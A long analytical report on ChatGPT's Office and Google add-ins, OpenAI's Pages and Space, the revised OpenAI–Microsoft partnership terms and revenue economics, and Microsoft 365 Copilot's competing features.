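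In PowerPoint, ChatGPT can also review a deck without editing it. Windows Report singled out this feature, which looks for gaps in the argument and questions that executives might ask. The limit on charts is less serious than a bad export, because the user can still correct the chart's data by hand in PowerPoint.

Bob, a former consultant who writes for the add-in maker Deckary, read OpenAI's documentation on 1 November for *ChatGPT for Word* (2026) and found no statement on whether ChatGPT's edits appear as tracked changes. Deckary sells a competing Word add-in, but the advice to turn on Track Changes before starting and then check that Word recorded the edits is sound.

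Bob also built a test that any company could run, using a 478-word section of a business proposal with eleven planted mistakes. In one of them, the fees add up to $412,000 but the stated total is $386,000. One request is for ChatGPT to correct the total, the headings and two other details, and to "change nothing else". Whether ChatGPT follows that instruction would matter to a lawyer or an accountant, since OpenAI warns that it can change content the user meant to keep. Bob had not run the test in ChatGPT for Word, so there is no score.

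The add-ins keep their chats separate from the main ChatGPT history and cannot use ChatGPT's memory, so a user who has already told ChatGPT how the board likes its reports will have to explain it again in the side panel.

### Who must allow them, and what they cost

An individual can install the add-in from Microsoft's marketplace and sign in with a ChatGPT account. In a company, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Word*, the ChatGPT administrator can turn Word access on or off, and the Microsoft 365 administrator must also allow the add-in before employees can see it. The ChatGPT setting has been on by default since 1 October. If the company blocks Microsoft's marketplace, the Microsoft 365 administrator can still install the add-in by uploading a configuration file. Google Sheets users install their add-in from Google's marketplace, but a single permission in ChatGPT covers both Excel and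 Sheets.

OpenAI charges for the add-ins by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. On Plus and Pro, the add-ins share an allowance with ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so heavy work on presentations leaves less for other tasks. When the allowance runs out, users can continue with any credits they have bought. Business users also draw on their included allowance first, then on the company's shared credits. Enterprise customers pay according to their contract.

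The choice of model makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose a request sends ChatGPT 60,000 tokens of workbook and instructions, and ChatGPT produces 8,000 tokens in return. At the rates in OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, and ignoring the discount for text that OpenAI's servers have recently processed, the default model for Plus and Pro users in Word, GPT-5.6 Sol, would use:

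(60,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 100) + (8,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 500) = 6 + 4 = 10 credits

The stronger GPT-6 Astra would use 25 credits for the same amount of text, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model that Free and Go users get in Word, would use about half a credit. OpenAI estimates that a typical message uses 5 to 20 credits in Excel or Sheets and 10 to 50 in PowerPoint, so ten rounds of changes to a deck could use 100 to 500 credits.

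### Files that ChatGPT Work makes for other applications

Users can get an Office file without an add-in by asking ChatGPT Work for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. They can name the format and say what must stay unchanged, such as formulas or slide order. Work can also create native Google Docs, Sheets and Slides and edit existing ones. ChatGPT prompts the user for the account or file to use, and the user approves the action.

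Codex, part of the ChatGPT desktop app, can work directly in an open Excel workbook through the add-in. For example, it could run code to combine twelve monthly sales files and put the result in a sheet the user already has open. It cannot do this in Google Sheets, and OpenAI says that PowerPoint "is not included in this Work desktop flow at launch". ChatGPT can still make a PowerPoint file, but anyone who wants help with a deck already open in PowerPoint has to use the side panel there.

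Where a file is saved depends on where ChatGPT made it. ChatGPT may save files it makes in the cloud to Space or the older Library. Files made locally in the desktop app may stay in a folder on that computer and not appear in ChatGPT on the web or a phone.

Template-Creator, the tool for company deck templates, also makes templates for documents and spreadsheets. The user selects it in Work, attaches a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file or links to a Google equivalent, and explains what should stay the same and what should change. For a quarterly report, the headings and table columns might stay the same while the figures and commentary change.

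An administrator has to publish a template before colleagues can install it as a plugin. On the desktop, the author can send it as a ZIP file instead, but should first check that the example inside contains no confidential figures. A template based on a Google file keeps a link to the original, so colleagues need permission to open that file. Templates made on the web do not sync with those Codex saves locally, so a finance department could end up with two versions of its house style.

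### ChatGPT in Microsoft Teams and Slack

OpenAI made ChatGPT available to Enterprise customers in Slack and Microsoft Teams on the day it launched Pages. OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory now lists the app as available to Business customers too. Users can type @ChatGPT in a channel to ask for, say, a project update based on the discussion above, and ChatGPT replies in the same thread.

According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, the assistant runs through a service account that an administrator sets up and connects to company tools, not through the account of the person asking. An employee may therefore be able to open a contract that @ChatGPT cannot. As with team tasks, @ChatGPT can also reveal information from files that some people in the channel cannot open, because everyone there sees the reply. For some requests, ChatGPT asks to use the employee's own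 apps, and approving this does not let colleagues use them.

In Slack, @ChatGPT doesn't respond to guests or work in channels that a company shares with another organisation, so an advertising agency couldn't use it in a joint channel with a client. In Teams, employees must connect a Microsoft account for some tasks with files, and the company's Microsoft administrator may have to approve that access. Connecting Teams to ChatGPT as a source of information is a separate step, and OpenAI requires a Microsoft administrator's consent for it.

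### One quarterly report by two routes

Suppose a finance manager has to write a quarterly report with a table of sales by region, then make ten slides for the board. The figures are in an Excel workbook, and the regional managers have sent notes. The company pays for both Microsoft 365 and ChatGPT Business, and has Space.

To stay in Office, the manager opens the workbook and asks ChatGPT to check the formulas and add a summary sheet. The Word add-in can't read a workbook on the manager's laptop, so the manager pastes the summary table and notes into Word before asking for a draft. Once the report is right, the manager attaches it in PowerPoint and asks for ten slides in the style of the company's template. OpenAI suggests almost the same request, a ten-slide board update built from notes and performance figures. After checking the slides, the manager has one Word file and one PowerPoint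 file.

To work in Space, the manager uploads the workbook and notes and asks ChatGPT Work to turn them into a page with the sales table. After correcting the page, the manager asks for a ten-slide deck in Space. Colleagues comment on both. The board expects Office files, so the manager exports the deck to PowerPoint. OpenAI names no export format for pages, so the manager asks Work to make a separate Word document. The manager then has to check both files again, and the originals are still in Space.

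| | Office with the add-ins | Space with export at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Moving material between steps | The manager pastes or attaches it in each application | ChatGPT can use the sources, page and deck in one place |
| Finished items | Two files | A page, a deck and two exported files |
| Where the working copy lives | Wherever the company keeps its Office files, such as SharePoint | OpenAI's servers |
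| Whose software people need to edit it | Microsoft's | OpenAI's, until export |

Suppose someone notices the day before the meeting that the report gives sales in the north as €2.4 million instead of €2.1 million. In Office, the manager corrects the workbook, the table and the slide, and directors who open the shared files see the new figure. In Space, ChatGPT could correct every mention on the page and in the deck after one request, but the manager would then have to make both Office files again and replace the directors' copies.

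Space is therefore more convenient while the figures and the argument are still changing, and Office is safer once people outside the team have the files. A company that uses Google Workspace can avoid exporting by having Work create native Google files.

Both routes split the work between OpenAI and Microsoft. In Office, ChatGPT has to process the text, and OpenAI warns that Microsoft's marketplace terms may allow Microsoft to read the workbook, attachments and prompts. A Microsoft administrator can also remove the add-in, though the files would still open in Word and PowerPoint. In Space, OpenAI stores the working copy and runs the model. The manager uses Microsoft's software only to open the exported files, after most of the writing is done.

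### Do the add-ins protect Office or weaken it?

One view is that the add-ins help keep Office in place. A company that gets ChatGPT inside Excel has one less reason to move its spreadsheets elsewhere, and it keeps paying Microsoft for the application. Bob's advice to use ChatGPT for early drafts and then a tool built for Word before the document goes out fits this view, although Bob sells such a tool and so has an interest in recommending it. Other AI companies have also built add-ins for Office. Anthropic has one for using Claude in Word, and Hale (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*, reported on another in July.

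The opposing view is that the add-ins teach people to start with ChatGPT, which makes the application less important. Shipper, the early tester of Space, concluded that OpenAI meant it to replace Word and Google Docs. Altman's complaint at DevDay that almost no productivity software suits teams working with agents also suggests this aim. Someone who already asks ChatGPT for every draft in Word would have less to learn when moving to Pages.

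OpenAI's prices partly support this second view. OpenAI's rate card for organisations lists the newer GPT-6.1 Sol only in Work and Codex, at half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in the add-ins. The request that used 10 credits in the side panel would use 5 in Work. A company trying to save credits therefore has a reason to start documents in ChatGPT, even if it finishes them in Word.

The Word add-in keeps its chats separate from those in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT does not yet remember what a user has done in Word. This suggests that drawing Office users into Space is not OpenAI's main aim. After a year of drafting in the side panel, a user would be familiar with ChatGPT but would have no history there to build on, and all their documents would still be in Microsoft's format. For now, the add-ins probably do more to keep Office in use than to replace it.

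At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot, so its customers can also start from an assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*).

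## The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft earns money from ChatGPT even when a customer uses it instead of Word. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and rents computers from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The two companies have published only summaries of their contract. Nothing in the summaries prevents OpenAI from selling office software, or Microsoft from using OpenAI's models in products that compete with ChatGPT.

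### How the terms changed in 2025 and 2026

The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, the company has promised OpenAI $13.0 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of it by the end of June 2026. Under the older terms, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which an AI system rivals or exceeds human intelligence. That end date was open to dispute, because OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain from denying it.

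On 28 October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. Both companies published the same summary of the main terms, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). The agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing work. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and OpenAI could develop some products with outside partners.

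OpenAI soon used its new freedom to make a deal with Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. The companies renegotiated instead. Microsoft (2026) announced the result on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, and OpenAI again published the same terms.

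| Subject | Agreement of October 2025 | Position since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27% | About 25% at the end of June |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
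| Share of revenue that Microsoft pays OpenAI | Still in place | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Azure only for its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, until AGI | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | A further $250 billion | No change announced |

These terms appear to remain in force in December 2026. At the end of October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described the $250 billion of Azure purchases as planned.

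Microsoft's stake shrank because OpenAI reorganised and other investors put in money, but the stake's value rose. Microsoft put it at about $135 billion in October 2025. In June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, OpenAI had a valuation of $852 billion, which would make a 25% stake worth about $213 billion.

The April statement is much shorter than the October statement and omits several of the earlier terms. In October, for example, the companies set limits on the computing power Microsoft could use if it developed AGI with OpenAI's technology. They have not announced whether those limits still apply.

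### What each company may do to compete

Neither statement has a clause on office software or reserves any type of application for Microsoft. The closest thing to a restriction is in Microsoft's April statement, under which OpenAI must release its products on Azure before any other cloud, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what they need. Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft lacks a capability and also declines to add it. The rule could affect where Pages was hosted at launch, but not whether OpenAI could offer it. If Pages does run on Azure, Microsoft earns money from hosting a competitor to Word.

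Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for Office, and neither statement bars it from using them to compete with ChatGPT. The licence also covers OpenAI's products. In October 2025 the companies excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights, but they announced no such exception for document editors. Microsoft may therefore have rights to some of the technology in Pages. This is less certain than its right to the models, because the companies have not published a definition of "products" or explained what Microsoft may do with them.

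The October terms gave Microsoft shorter access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. That access would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. The companies excluded from research both model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the code for running and fine-tuning a model. Microsoft kept its rights to the weights and code, which it would need to adapt an OpenAI model to Word or Excel.

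OpenAI has no published licence to Microsoft's Office code in return. In April it gained the freedom to offer its models to others, so a company that competes with Office could now build on the same models as Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission.

The full contract could still contain a restriction that the summaries leave out. It presumably also defines which sales count towards the revenue share and what happens if either side breaks the agreement. More of it may become public if OpenAI sells shares on the stock market, because a public prospectus would normally describe a contract this important. OpenAI has filed confidentially with the regulator to go public, but it said in June that it had not decided on the timing and that going public "may be a while", according to Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*.

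### How much Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly filing that it recorded another $10 billion in the next three months, about 11% of its total revenue. The $10 billion was about two-thirds more than the quarterly average for the previous year, and more than Microsoft's revenue from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from the combined sales of Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

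The annual figure combines the revenue share with OpenAI's other payments, such as those for Azure. Microsoft does not report the two separately, so outsiders can't work out how much comes from ChatGPT's customers and how much from OpenAI's spending on computing. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to a quarter of the year's revenue from the partnership.

Much of Microsoft's expected business also depends on OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion in signed contracts it had yet to fulfil, and 45% of that came from OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*. That share is worth about $281 billion. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI.

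Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is harder to turn into income. Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion in net gains on the investment in the year to June 2026, after $4.8 billion in losses the year before. These figures reflect the change in what Microsoft would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, rather than a 25% share of OpenAI's profit or loss. Most of the gain came from the reorganisation rather than from profits at OpenAI, because the reorganisation left Microsoft with a smaller share of a company that had more assets.

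### What 100 dollars is worth to Microsoft

Neither company has published the percentage of a ChatGPT customer's payment that OpenAI passes on to Microsoft, but Quartz (2026) cited a source who told CNBC that it is 20% and did not change in April. Mawson also gives 20%. If the rate applies to the whole price and OpenAI has not reached the cap, Microsoft would receive $4 a month from a new $20 Plus subscription. Collecting this money costs Microsoft almost nothing, so nearly all of it is profit.

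The stake adds cash only if OpenAI pays a dividend or Microsoft sells shares. On paper, it gives Microsoft a claim on about a quarter of whatever OpenAI earns from the sale. After the revenue share, OpenAI has $80 left:

- If serving the customer cost nothing, Microsoft's claim would be 25% of $80, or $20.
- If it cost $50, the claim would be 25% of $30, or $7.50.
- If it cost more than $80, the sale would add to OpenAI's losses and slightly reduce the value of the stake.

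OpenAI was still making an overall loss in June, according to the market watchers Mawson cites, so it is reasonable to count Microsoft's stake as zero. The stake could gain more on paper if investors value a growing company at many times its annual sales, but they would also value Microsoft lower for losing subscribers.

If a customer cancels a $100 Microsoft 365 subscription, Microsoft loses the revenue but saves the cost of serving that customer. Its company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after such costs, was 68% from July to September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Microsoft reported the same percentage a year earlier for its cloud business, which includes the online part of Microsoft 365. If that margin applies to the subscription, Microsoft loses $68 in profit.

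The loss would be $50 at Microsoft's operating margin, but that margin also subtracts the costs of research, sales and administration, which Microsoft would not cut in proportion when one customer leaves. The true loss on Office may well be higher than $68, because that figure uses the company-wide margin, which is lowered by the expensive hardware that AI computing needs.

| What the customer does | Revenue share | Lost profit on Microsoft 365 | Net effect on Microsoft |
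|---|---|---|---|
| Buys ChatGPT for $100 and keeps Microsoft 365 | $20 | $0 | +$20 |
| Buys ChatGPT for $100 and cancels Microsoft 365 for $100 | $20 | $68 | −$48 |
| Already pays for ChatGPT, and cancels Microsoft 365 for $100 | No additional payment | $68 | −$68 |

Pages and Slides make the worst case for Microsoft more likely, in which it loses a subscription and receives no additional revenue share from OpenAI to offset the loss. OpenAI includes the editors in its eligible plans, so a ChatGPT subscriber who switches to them from Word and PowerPoint pays OpenAI no more than before.

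Microsoft gains overall from new ChatGPT customers if fewer than about 29 in every 100 of them cancel an Office subscription of the same price (20 ÷ 68 = 0.29). Counting the stake at $20, its highest value in this example, raises the limit to about 59 in 100.

Azure could reduce Microsoft's loss. At Microsoft's company-wide margin, each $10 that OpenAI spends on Azure to serve the customer adds $6.80 to Microsoft's profit, although renting out AI hardware probably has a lower margin. To make up the $48 lost when a new ChatGPT customer drops Office, OpenAI would have to spend about $71 on Azure for that customer. After the revenue share, OpenAI would have only about $9 left for everything else.

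The cap reduces the value of the revenue share to Microsoft. The aggregator Particle News puts the cap at $38 billion, a figure neither company has confirmed. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that amount after $190 billion of sales. Average sales of $47.5 billion a year from 2027 to 2030 would be enough, even without counting earlier payments. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, another ChatGPT subscription gets Microsoft the money a little sooner but does not increase the total.

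### Partners that also compete

In its annual report, Microsoft lists "AI-first application companies" among Office's competitors. It names none, but OpenAI fits the description now that it sells a document editor. Microsoft also says that its AI products compete with those of "frontier model providers", the companies that build the most advanced models, and that some of these providers are current or potential partners. It adds that many of the partners that supply its AI technology "compete with us with respect to certain products and services".

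Microsoft published this in the summer, before OpenAI announced Pages, so it is not a reaction to the launch. Part of it comes from the section on risks, where companies tend to mention anything that might later hurt the share price. Still, Microsoft warns that some partners are also large Azure customers and may change how much they buy, which describes OpenAI's position rather well.

OpenAI's public statements about Microsoft have been friendlier. When the April terms came out, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote on LinkedIn that Microsoft "will remain our primary cloud partner" and that OpenAI's products would now be available on all clouds, according to W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*. Altman complained about productivity software at DevDay but did not name Office.

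Executives at the two companies do not appear to have publicly discussed what the new editors mean for the partnership. Microsoft released its figure of $10 billion on 28 October, twelve days after OpenAI began rolling out Slides. But the figure covers the quarter that ended on 30 September, the day after Pages launched, so investors cannot use it to judge whether Microsoft is losing customers to the editors.

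### Whether the launch strains the partnership

There are good reasons to expect strain. Microsoft loses more when a customer leaves Office than it gains from the revenue share, and it has a lot of office business to lose. At the end of June, the division that includes Microsoft 365 and LinkedIn had $57.9 billion in unearned revenue, which is money billed for services not yet delivered. The dispute over Amazon showed that Microsoft will object when OpenAI takes business elsewhere. Investors seem to have seen the April terms as a loss for Microsoft, whose shares fell about 3% on the news while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

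Microsoft has meanwhile reduced its reliance on OpenAI's models. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) described a shift to a mix of Microsoft's own models and those of other companies. Microsoft uses Anthropic's Claude in Copilot and owns a stake in Anthropic that added $3.2 billion to its results from April to June. These moves began before Pages, so they cannot be a response to it, but they may show that the partnership had already loosened.

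The other view is that Microsoft had already accepted this kind of competition. It renegotiated the contract twice in the eleven months before the launch. In October 2025 the companies said the new terms would let each of them "independently continue advancing innovation and growth", and in April they promised each other "the flexibility to pursue new opportunities". Microsoft could have asked for a limit on office software either time, but the published terms don't include one. They do give Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's products and a revenue share that no longer depends on AGI.

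The published evidence supports the second view on the contract, since OpenAI was free to launch the editors, and the first view on the business, since Microsoft still loses revenue when a customer cancels Office. Both companies have strong reasons to avoid a public split, because Microsoft gets about a ninth of its revenue from OpenAI and OpenAI relies on Microsoft as its main cloud provider.

The contract becomes less favourable to Microsoft over time. OpenAI's revenue-share payments end after 2030, or sooner if they reach the cap. After that, Microsoft would receive money from a former Office customer's spending on ChatGPT only through Azure and its stake in OpenAI. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032.

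## Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's own AI for Office

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models allows it to sell Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that competes with ChatGPT and works inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Copilot also has its own app, where those three programs can open beside a chat. A company that already uses Office would therefore have to compare OpenAI's editors with Copilot as well as with Word and PowerPoint.

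### What Copilot does in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

The user opens Copilot in a side panel in each application and describes the task. Copilot can then carry out several steps in the open file, and the user can review and reverse the edits, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft announces wave 3 of 365 Copilot with agentic AI*. In Excel, for example, it can set up a sales forecast with tables, formulas and charts, and refresh the inputs later.

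Microsoft added Copilot features to Word, Excel and PowerPoint during the autumn. *Microsoft Copilot September 2026 updates* (Office Watch, 2026) reported that Copilot in Word now cites its sources and that PowerPoint has Skills, which are saved instructions for common jobs. According to a statement by Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, reprinted in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026), Excel users can see what Copilot or a colleague changed and why. He also said that Copilot in PowerPoint keeps decks in a company's style and can apply a custom template. In October, Microsoft (2026) added a legal plugin to Word, and skills for accounting and data cleanup to Excel.

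On paper, Copilot is a better choice for a formal company deck than OpenAI's PowerPoint add-in, which may struggle with complex templates and custom fonts. But Spataro's statement is marketing, so a company should test Copilot with the same trial deck it would use for an export from ChatGPT Slides.

The newest part of Microsoft 365 Copilot is Office in Copilot, which lets a user ask for a launch brief or a budget in the Copilot app and get a Word document or Excel workbook. Colleagues can edit the file at the same time, and changes also appear in the regular Word or Excel application.

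This avoids the main weakness of ChatGPT Slides, where an exported deck and the one in Space can become different over time. With Office in Copilot, a project lead and a finance director would work on the same PowerPoint file, even if only the lead opened Copilot.

### How Copilot uses a company's email, files and calendar

Copilot can draw on work that a customer already keeps with Microsoft. It does this through Work IQ, which connects Copilot to a user's files, emails, calendar and other data, and builds a memory from the user's interactions, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Expands Copilot's Role in Office, Outlook and Security at Ignite 2025* (2025).

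Suppose a director asks why checkout is late, and the lead of the online-shop project asks Copilot to draft a reply. The explanation may be spread across an email from the payment company, a Teams chat with the legal department and the transcript of Tuesday's meeting. Copilot can use all three if the lead has permission to open them. ChatGPT could also read the email and the chat, but only after the lead or an administrator had connected Outlook and Teams.

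The advantage is smaller for a company that keeps its work outside Microsoft 365. Microsoft warns that Copilot Pages, its shared document editor, works mainly with content stored in Microsoft 365 and may not fully support other sources. Microsoft is trying to fix this more generally with Microsoft IQ, a platform announced in November that gathers a company's data for agents and adds more than 350 connectors for other companies' products, as Constantin reported. The team in the earlier example, which used Slack and a Google Sheet, would need connectors like these before Copilot could write its Friday update.

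Copilot follows Microsoft 365's permissions, so it should not show an employee a file that the employee can't open. It also respects sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to its documents. These controls depend on the company's settings. If someone saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder that all staff can open, most employees would never have come across it, but Copilot might find it when someone asks about pay.

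As with OpenAI's Pages, someone who can open a restricted file could have Copilot add figures from it to a page that others can read. Microsoft's main advantage here is that a customer has to maintain only one set of permissions instead of two.

### What Copilot's agents can do

Home, the new first screen of the Copilot app, offers a choice between Chat and Cowork. Chat answers questions and writes first drafts. Cowork is an agent for longer jobs, such as a reply to a request for proposals or the documents a finance team prepares when it closes the books. ChatGPT has nearly the same division between Chat and Work, and other parts of the two products are almost as similar.

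| Purpose | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft's rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks that end in a finished file | ChatGPT Work | Cowork | General release of Home in November |
| Tasks that run on a schedule or after an event | Scheduled tasks | Automations | Worldwide from November |
| A personal agent that is always on | Dot | Autopilot | Early-access customers from November |
| A shared area for a team and its AI | Space | Workspaces | Worldwide from November |

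Some users may not have Home yet, despite its "general release". Microsoft still tells users in its guide to Copilot Pages that Home is rolling out and that their app may look different.

Autopilot is the most ambitious of the agents. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) described it as a new version of an agent called Scout. Once the user gives it a name, a role and a goal, it can watch channels, follow up on messages and return to a project without a new request. Like a dot, it has its own computer in the cloud. It also has its own account, mailbox and files. Microsoft says approval rules keep important actions under human control.

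A separate account could make an agent easier to control. An administrator might be able to let Autopilot read the project folder but not its owner's entire mailbox. However, the agent is more useful when it can read more, so many owners will probably ask for wider access.

Microsoft also sells Agent 365, which companies use to track their agents and what those agents cost. Constantin reported that it already manages 50 million agents. Companies can also connect their specialist dots to it, so Microsoft could earn money from managing OpenAI's agents even where Autopilot loses to them.

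A fourth feature, Code, builds small applications from a description. Someone who would otherwise track late deliveries in a spreadsheet could ask for an app with a form and a dashboard, and share it with the team.

### Copilot Pages and OpenAI's Pages

Microsoft offered Copilot Pages before OpenAI announced Pages, and the basic idea is the same. A useful answer in a chat tends to scroll out of view, so the user turns it into a lasting document that colleagues can edit.

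The user makes a page by choosing "Edit in Pages" under a Copilot reply, or by starting a new chat and selecting the option to draft a page. The page opens beside the chat. The user can type on it, ask Copilot to change it, or ask questions about its contents. It can include interactive charts and dashboards. Colleagues who receive the page can work on it without seeing the chat that produced it.

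| | Copilot Pages | OpenAI's Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new chat or a reply in an existing one | A conversation, a template or a blank document |
| Shared editing | Several people at once, with Copilot | Several people at once, with ChatGPT; comments can also give instructions to an agent |
| Conversion | To Word or PowerPoint | OpenAI names no export format |
| Self-updating | Microsoft's guides describe no such setting | "Keep updated", which draws on connected apps |
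| Who can use it | Work accounts with SharePoint or OneDrive storage, even without a Copilot licence, and most paying home users | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users with Space |

Conversion to Word is probably the most important difference for a company that deals with clients. A consultant can draft a proposal with colleagues in Copilot Pages, convert it to Word and send it to someone who has never used Copilot. The consultant will probably have to tidy up the document, since Microsoft warns that advanced formatting and layout changes may be limited in Copilot Pages.

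OpenAI has the advantage for documents that need to stay current. A Copilot page changes when someone edits it or asks Copilot to. Users could presumably automate a new status report every Friday. That would be less convenient than a page that stays in one place and updates its own figures, but safer, because someone could read the new report before replacing the old one.

When several people edit a page at once in Microsoft's version, Copilot's answers may not reflect every change until someone refreshes the page or asks again. If one person moves the launch from 3 March to 17 March while another is asking for a summary, the summary may still give the earlier date. Large pages with a lot of embedded content can also slow Copilot down.

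Office in Copilot makes the older Copilot Pages less necessary. A team that already knows it needs a Word document can now make one beside the chat instead of converting a page. Copilot Pages remains useful for notes, plans and comparisons that may never become a formal document, and OpenAI's Pages is also strongest for these uses.

### The choice between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

PowerPoint users can choose which company's AI edits their slides. Microsoft's *Choose your model when editing with Copilot in PowerPoint* lists the options as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Auto, which lets Copilot choose. Copilot returns to Auto after each session.

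The ChatGPT option in Copilot is easy to confuse with OpenAI's add-in for PowerPoint. The Copilot option requires a commercial Microsoft 365 Copilot subscription and a Microsoft account to sign in, while the add-in requires a ChatGPT account. An employee could have both in PowerPoint and get different results from them.

Microsoft's guide gives no starting date for the model menu, but Claude had a part in Copilot's Office tools by February 2026. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that new Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents would be released between 9 February and the end of that month to licensed users whose organisations had enabled Anthropic. These agents create and refine a file over several turns of a chat.

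For large customers, an administrator must first approve Anthropic as a sub-processor (a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf) in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. A bank or hospital may need its lawyers to review this beforehand, because an employee who chooses Claude may be sending it confidential slides. Microsoft also says not every model is available in every region.

*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that 90% of Copilot queries used the automatic mode rather than a model the user chose. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said this mode looks for the best combination of quality, speed and cost, and keeps customers from depending on one model.

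Automatic routing also gives Microsoft considerable power over its suppliers. If Claude makes better slides next month, or one of Microsoft's own models summarises emails more cheaply, Microsoft can switch models without asking millions of people to change a setting. OpenAI cannot do this with Pages unless it offers its competitors' models.

Microsoft has its own models, and Constantin reported that it launched new ones in November, led by MAI Code 2. The PowerPoint menu doesn't offer them by name. Copilot may use them for some of the automatic work, but the 90% figure covers every model Copilot can use, so it doesn't measure how much Copilot relies on Microsoft's. The menu does show that Microsoft is willing to offer a competitor's model alongside OpenAI's in one of its main products.

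### How large the business is

Microsoft's revenue from July to September 2026 was $92.3 billion, up 19% from a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Microsoft 365 revenue grew 17% for both organisations and consumers. Microsoft puts growth for organisations at 18% after adjusting for an unusual benefit in the previous year.

Microsoft gives no dollar figure for Microsoft 365 in the business highlights of the same results. It includes Microsoft 365 in a division called Agents and Infra, which had revenue of $76.8 billion. That division also contains Azure, so Microsoft 365's revenue must be well below that total.

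The growth rate is a more useful baseline for measuring OpenAI's effect. The quarter ended the day after Pages launched, so 17% is roughly how fast Microsoft 365 was growing without competition from Pages. A fall to 10% over the following year would be worth investigating. But revenue growth combines new seats with higher prices and upgrades to more expensive plans, so revenue can keep rising for some time while a company loses users.

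Paid Copilot seats are harder to count. Millward reported that Microsoft disclosed no new total for Copilot users with its October results. Microsoft said that thousands of organisations had bought E7, a plan that includes Copilot, Agent 365 and security products. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that E7 had "millions" of paid seats. That implies that at least two million people have paid access to Copilot through E7, not counting customers who buy Copilot separately.

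Large organisations seem to be buying Copilot quickly. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats grew more than eightfold in a year. These customers are hard for OpenAI to win because they have often spent months on contracts, permissions and training. But they also have the most to gain from dropping Copilot if their staff don't use it.

### How much people use Copilot, and what it saves

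Nadella said that by October the number of people using Copilot each day had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year. He also said that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July, and that the number of customers paying for use beyond their licences had grown by more than 75% in the quarter.

These are large increases, but Nadella gave no totals. A fivefold rise could be from one million daily users to five million, or from ten million to fifty million, and the second would be far more serious competition for ChatGPT. A daily user could also be someone who asked for one email summary or someone who spent the whole afternoon on a financial model.

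Chris Regan, who runs a company that sells and manages Microsoft products, told Millward that most customers stayed within the AI use included in their licences. Some employees, though, used up their monthly quota in a week and kept asking for more, and they were often people Regan never expected to use agents. This is one seller's impression, but it suggests that average use can hide a small group who depend on Copilot and a larger group who hardly open it.

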